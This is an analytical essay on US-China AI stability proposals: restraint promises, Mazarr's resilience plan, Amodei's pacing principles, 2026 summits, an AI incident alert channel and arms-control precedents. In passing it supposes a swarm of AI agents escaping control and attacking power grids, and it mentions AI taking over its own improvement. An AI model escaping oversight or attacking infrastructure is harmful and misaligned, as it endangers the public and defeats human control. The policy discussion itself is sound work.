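A rival that was certain the United States would dominate it would need an almost perfect guarantee. Patell and Guest argue that real governments will be less certain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to dominate them.

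Suppose a rival rates trampling as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 30, and so attacks if it thinks trampling is more than 30 percent likely. If it is sure that the United States will get the advantage, Washington has to persuade it that the chance of misuse is below 30 percent. If it thinks the United States has only a 40 percent chance of getting the advantage, Washington only has to persuade it that the chance of misuse is below 75 percent. Measures too weak to prevent a war in the first case could therefore prevent one in the second.

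The promise may not have to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs protection only until then. This fits the earlier result that a temporary decline gives a much weaker motive for war than a permanent one.

But uncertainty can also increase fear if a rival wrongly suspects a breakthrough. Restraint in this sense also covers only threats to a country's survival. The United States could keep such a promise and still use its AI lead to settle the dispute over Taiwan on its own terms, and the paper's proposals do little to prevent this.

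The promise would also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as part of American state power.

### Relying less on promises

Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* requires less trust. He calls it "Resilient Equilibrium" and offers it as an alternative to deterrence by threatened sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its own society and AI systems hard to disable.

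Mazarr considers the last of these the most important. He compares it to Cold War nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, since each government could safely wait as long as it knew it could still retaliate. A broken promise would therefore do less damage than in Patell and Guest's extreme case.

The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country suddenly has to choose between war and submission. He thinks Chinese experts mostly see the competition this way too. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, as Amodei fears, governments may have less time to build defenses than Mazarr assumed. But even if software advances very quickly, countries will still need time to build factories, test weapons and train troops, which supports his view that no single breakthrough will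 decide everything.

### What companies and governments tried in 2026

The proposals that went furthest in 2026 concerned companies. Fortune (2026) reported that staff at AI companies signed a letter in July asking for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, with international coordination. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

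Anthropic committed to the first step by itself and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. That month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing the frontier

A law would bind Anthropic's competitors and make it harder for Anthropic to change its mind. Evaluators can't stop a company from breaking a commitment, but they can make it harder to do so secretly. Evaluators would do less to reassure Beijing, which would have to trust people an American company had given access. In both essays, Amodei also wants Washington to maintain its export controls on China while it seeks coordination.

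The two governments moved more slowly. At the May summit where they endorsed "constructive strategic stability," Trump and Xi also agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials saw a benefit for Washington in using the talks to learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. But according to a summary in CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), the summit showed how little progress the two sides had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls.

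On September 20, in New York talks that left out chip controls, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations. (The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024.) Trump and Xi approved the channel at the White House that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also promised another exchange on AI risks and benefits no later than November.

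A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese power companies, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and share what it knew about stopping it. This would help only if someone in Beijing answered and the government believed the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as late as November 17, it had not been specified publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert.

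It is not clear whether the full exchange planned for November took place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted more coordination to keep AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. But Bessent's account of the results, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no exchange of testing methods.

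The main result he described was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations, so the agreement's scope is uncertain. It is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government can easily see whether an officer on the other side made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

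That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on China. Bessent saw no conflict because he thought the agreement on human control was unrelated to competition. By Patell and Guest's standards, Washington had used diplomacy to create a forum where it could later make commitments that require more sacrifice, but it had not yet made any.

### Whether a lead brings Beijing to the table

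Anthropic thinks Beijing will be more willing to negotiate on AI safety if the American lead is large. The opposite view is that states accept limits only when they are roughly equal, because a weaker state won't agree to stay behind. Earlier arms negotiations give some support to both views.

| Negotiation | Balance of power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921–22 | United States could outbuild Japan | Japan accepted three tons for every five American tons |
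| Atomic energy, 1946 | American monopoly | No agreement |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | United States well ahead of the Soviet Union | Ban on all but underground tests |
| Nuclear missiles, 1969–72 | Rough equality | Limits on both sides |
| Nuclear arms, 2020 | United States had more than ten times China's warheads | China refused to join talks |

The naval agreement is the best precedent for Anthropic. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it would have lost an unrestricted race, but the United States also made concessions. It opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 of its capital ships, 15 of them unfinished, and later promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. Japan was offered more than a permanent place in second rank, and it still gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. In 2020, by contrast, a Chinese official said Beijing would gladly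 join nuclear talks if Washington first cut its arsenal to China's level.

Five well-known cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that the size of the lead matters less than the terms of an agreement and how easily each side can check that the other is complying. Battleships are hard to hide, instruments can detect nuclear tests in the open air, and satellites can photograph missile silos, but an AI model is much easier to hide.

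A large US lead could also make China more willing to accept a mutual slowdown, but the United States less willing to make concessions for one. If the two countries slowed down equally, the gap between them would stay about the same, and China would give up its chance of closing it. That would be a lot to give up if Beijing thought the chance was 50 percent, but very little at 5 percent, when it might prefer a safer world in second place. But as China's chance shrinks, Washington has less reason to offer anything in return. Chinese leaders who expect to have enough chips in a few years also have a reason to wait for better terms.

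China's behavior in 2026 fits this reasoning. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Chinese officials rejected Amodei's September plan and that one commentator objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Less than two weeks later, China agreed to the incident channel, which requires the same of both countries and doesn't preserve anyone's lead.

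The US was more reluctant than Anthropic's claim suggests. Trump approved the channel in September but was still wary of new guardrails. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may have been more willing partly because China is behind, and his sincerity is hard to test. Still, an agreement needs both governments to be willing, and in 2026 the leading one seemed less interested in binding rules.

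### Whose choices each measure protects

The institutions of 1945 gave American allies choices they would not have had under simple domination, such as France's choice to send American troops home. An escrow of chips would similarly protect a rival's choices by making it harder for Washington to take them away. Both arrangements limit American freedom of action, but the United States might avoid a war as a result.

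AI systems that permanently refused to help with conquest would protect every country's survival, but they could close off choices for the world as a whole. Patell and Guest point out that people need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and a permanent guarantee would remove that ability. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in worse principles. Congressional control over first strikes is weaker but safer in this respect, because a later Congress can amend the law.

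Resilience protects the most choices and is the easiest politically, since a country can strengthen its power grid without anyone's permission. But poor countries may not be able to afford it, and a government that feels safe from retaliation may take more risks.

Pacing AI development could give everyone more time to make AI safe. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested that the United States might spend six months of a two-year lead on safety. But when combined with export controls, pacing protects America's freedom to choose more than China's, which is largely what Beijing objects to.

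The incident channel lets both governments ask what happened before retaliating. It does not include other countries, although an escaped swarm of AI agents could reach their networks just as easily.
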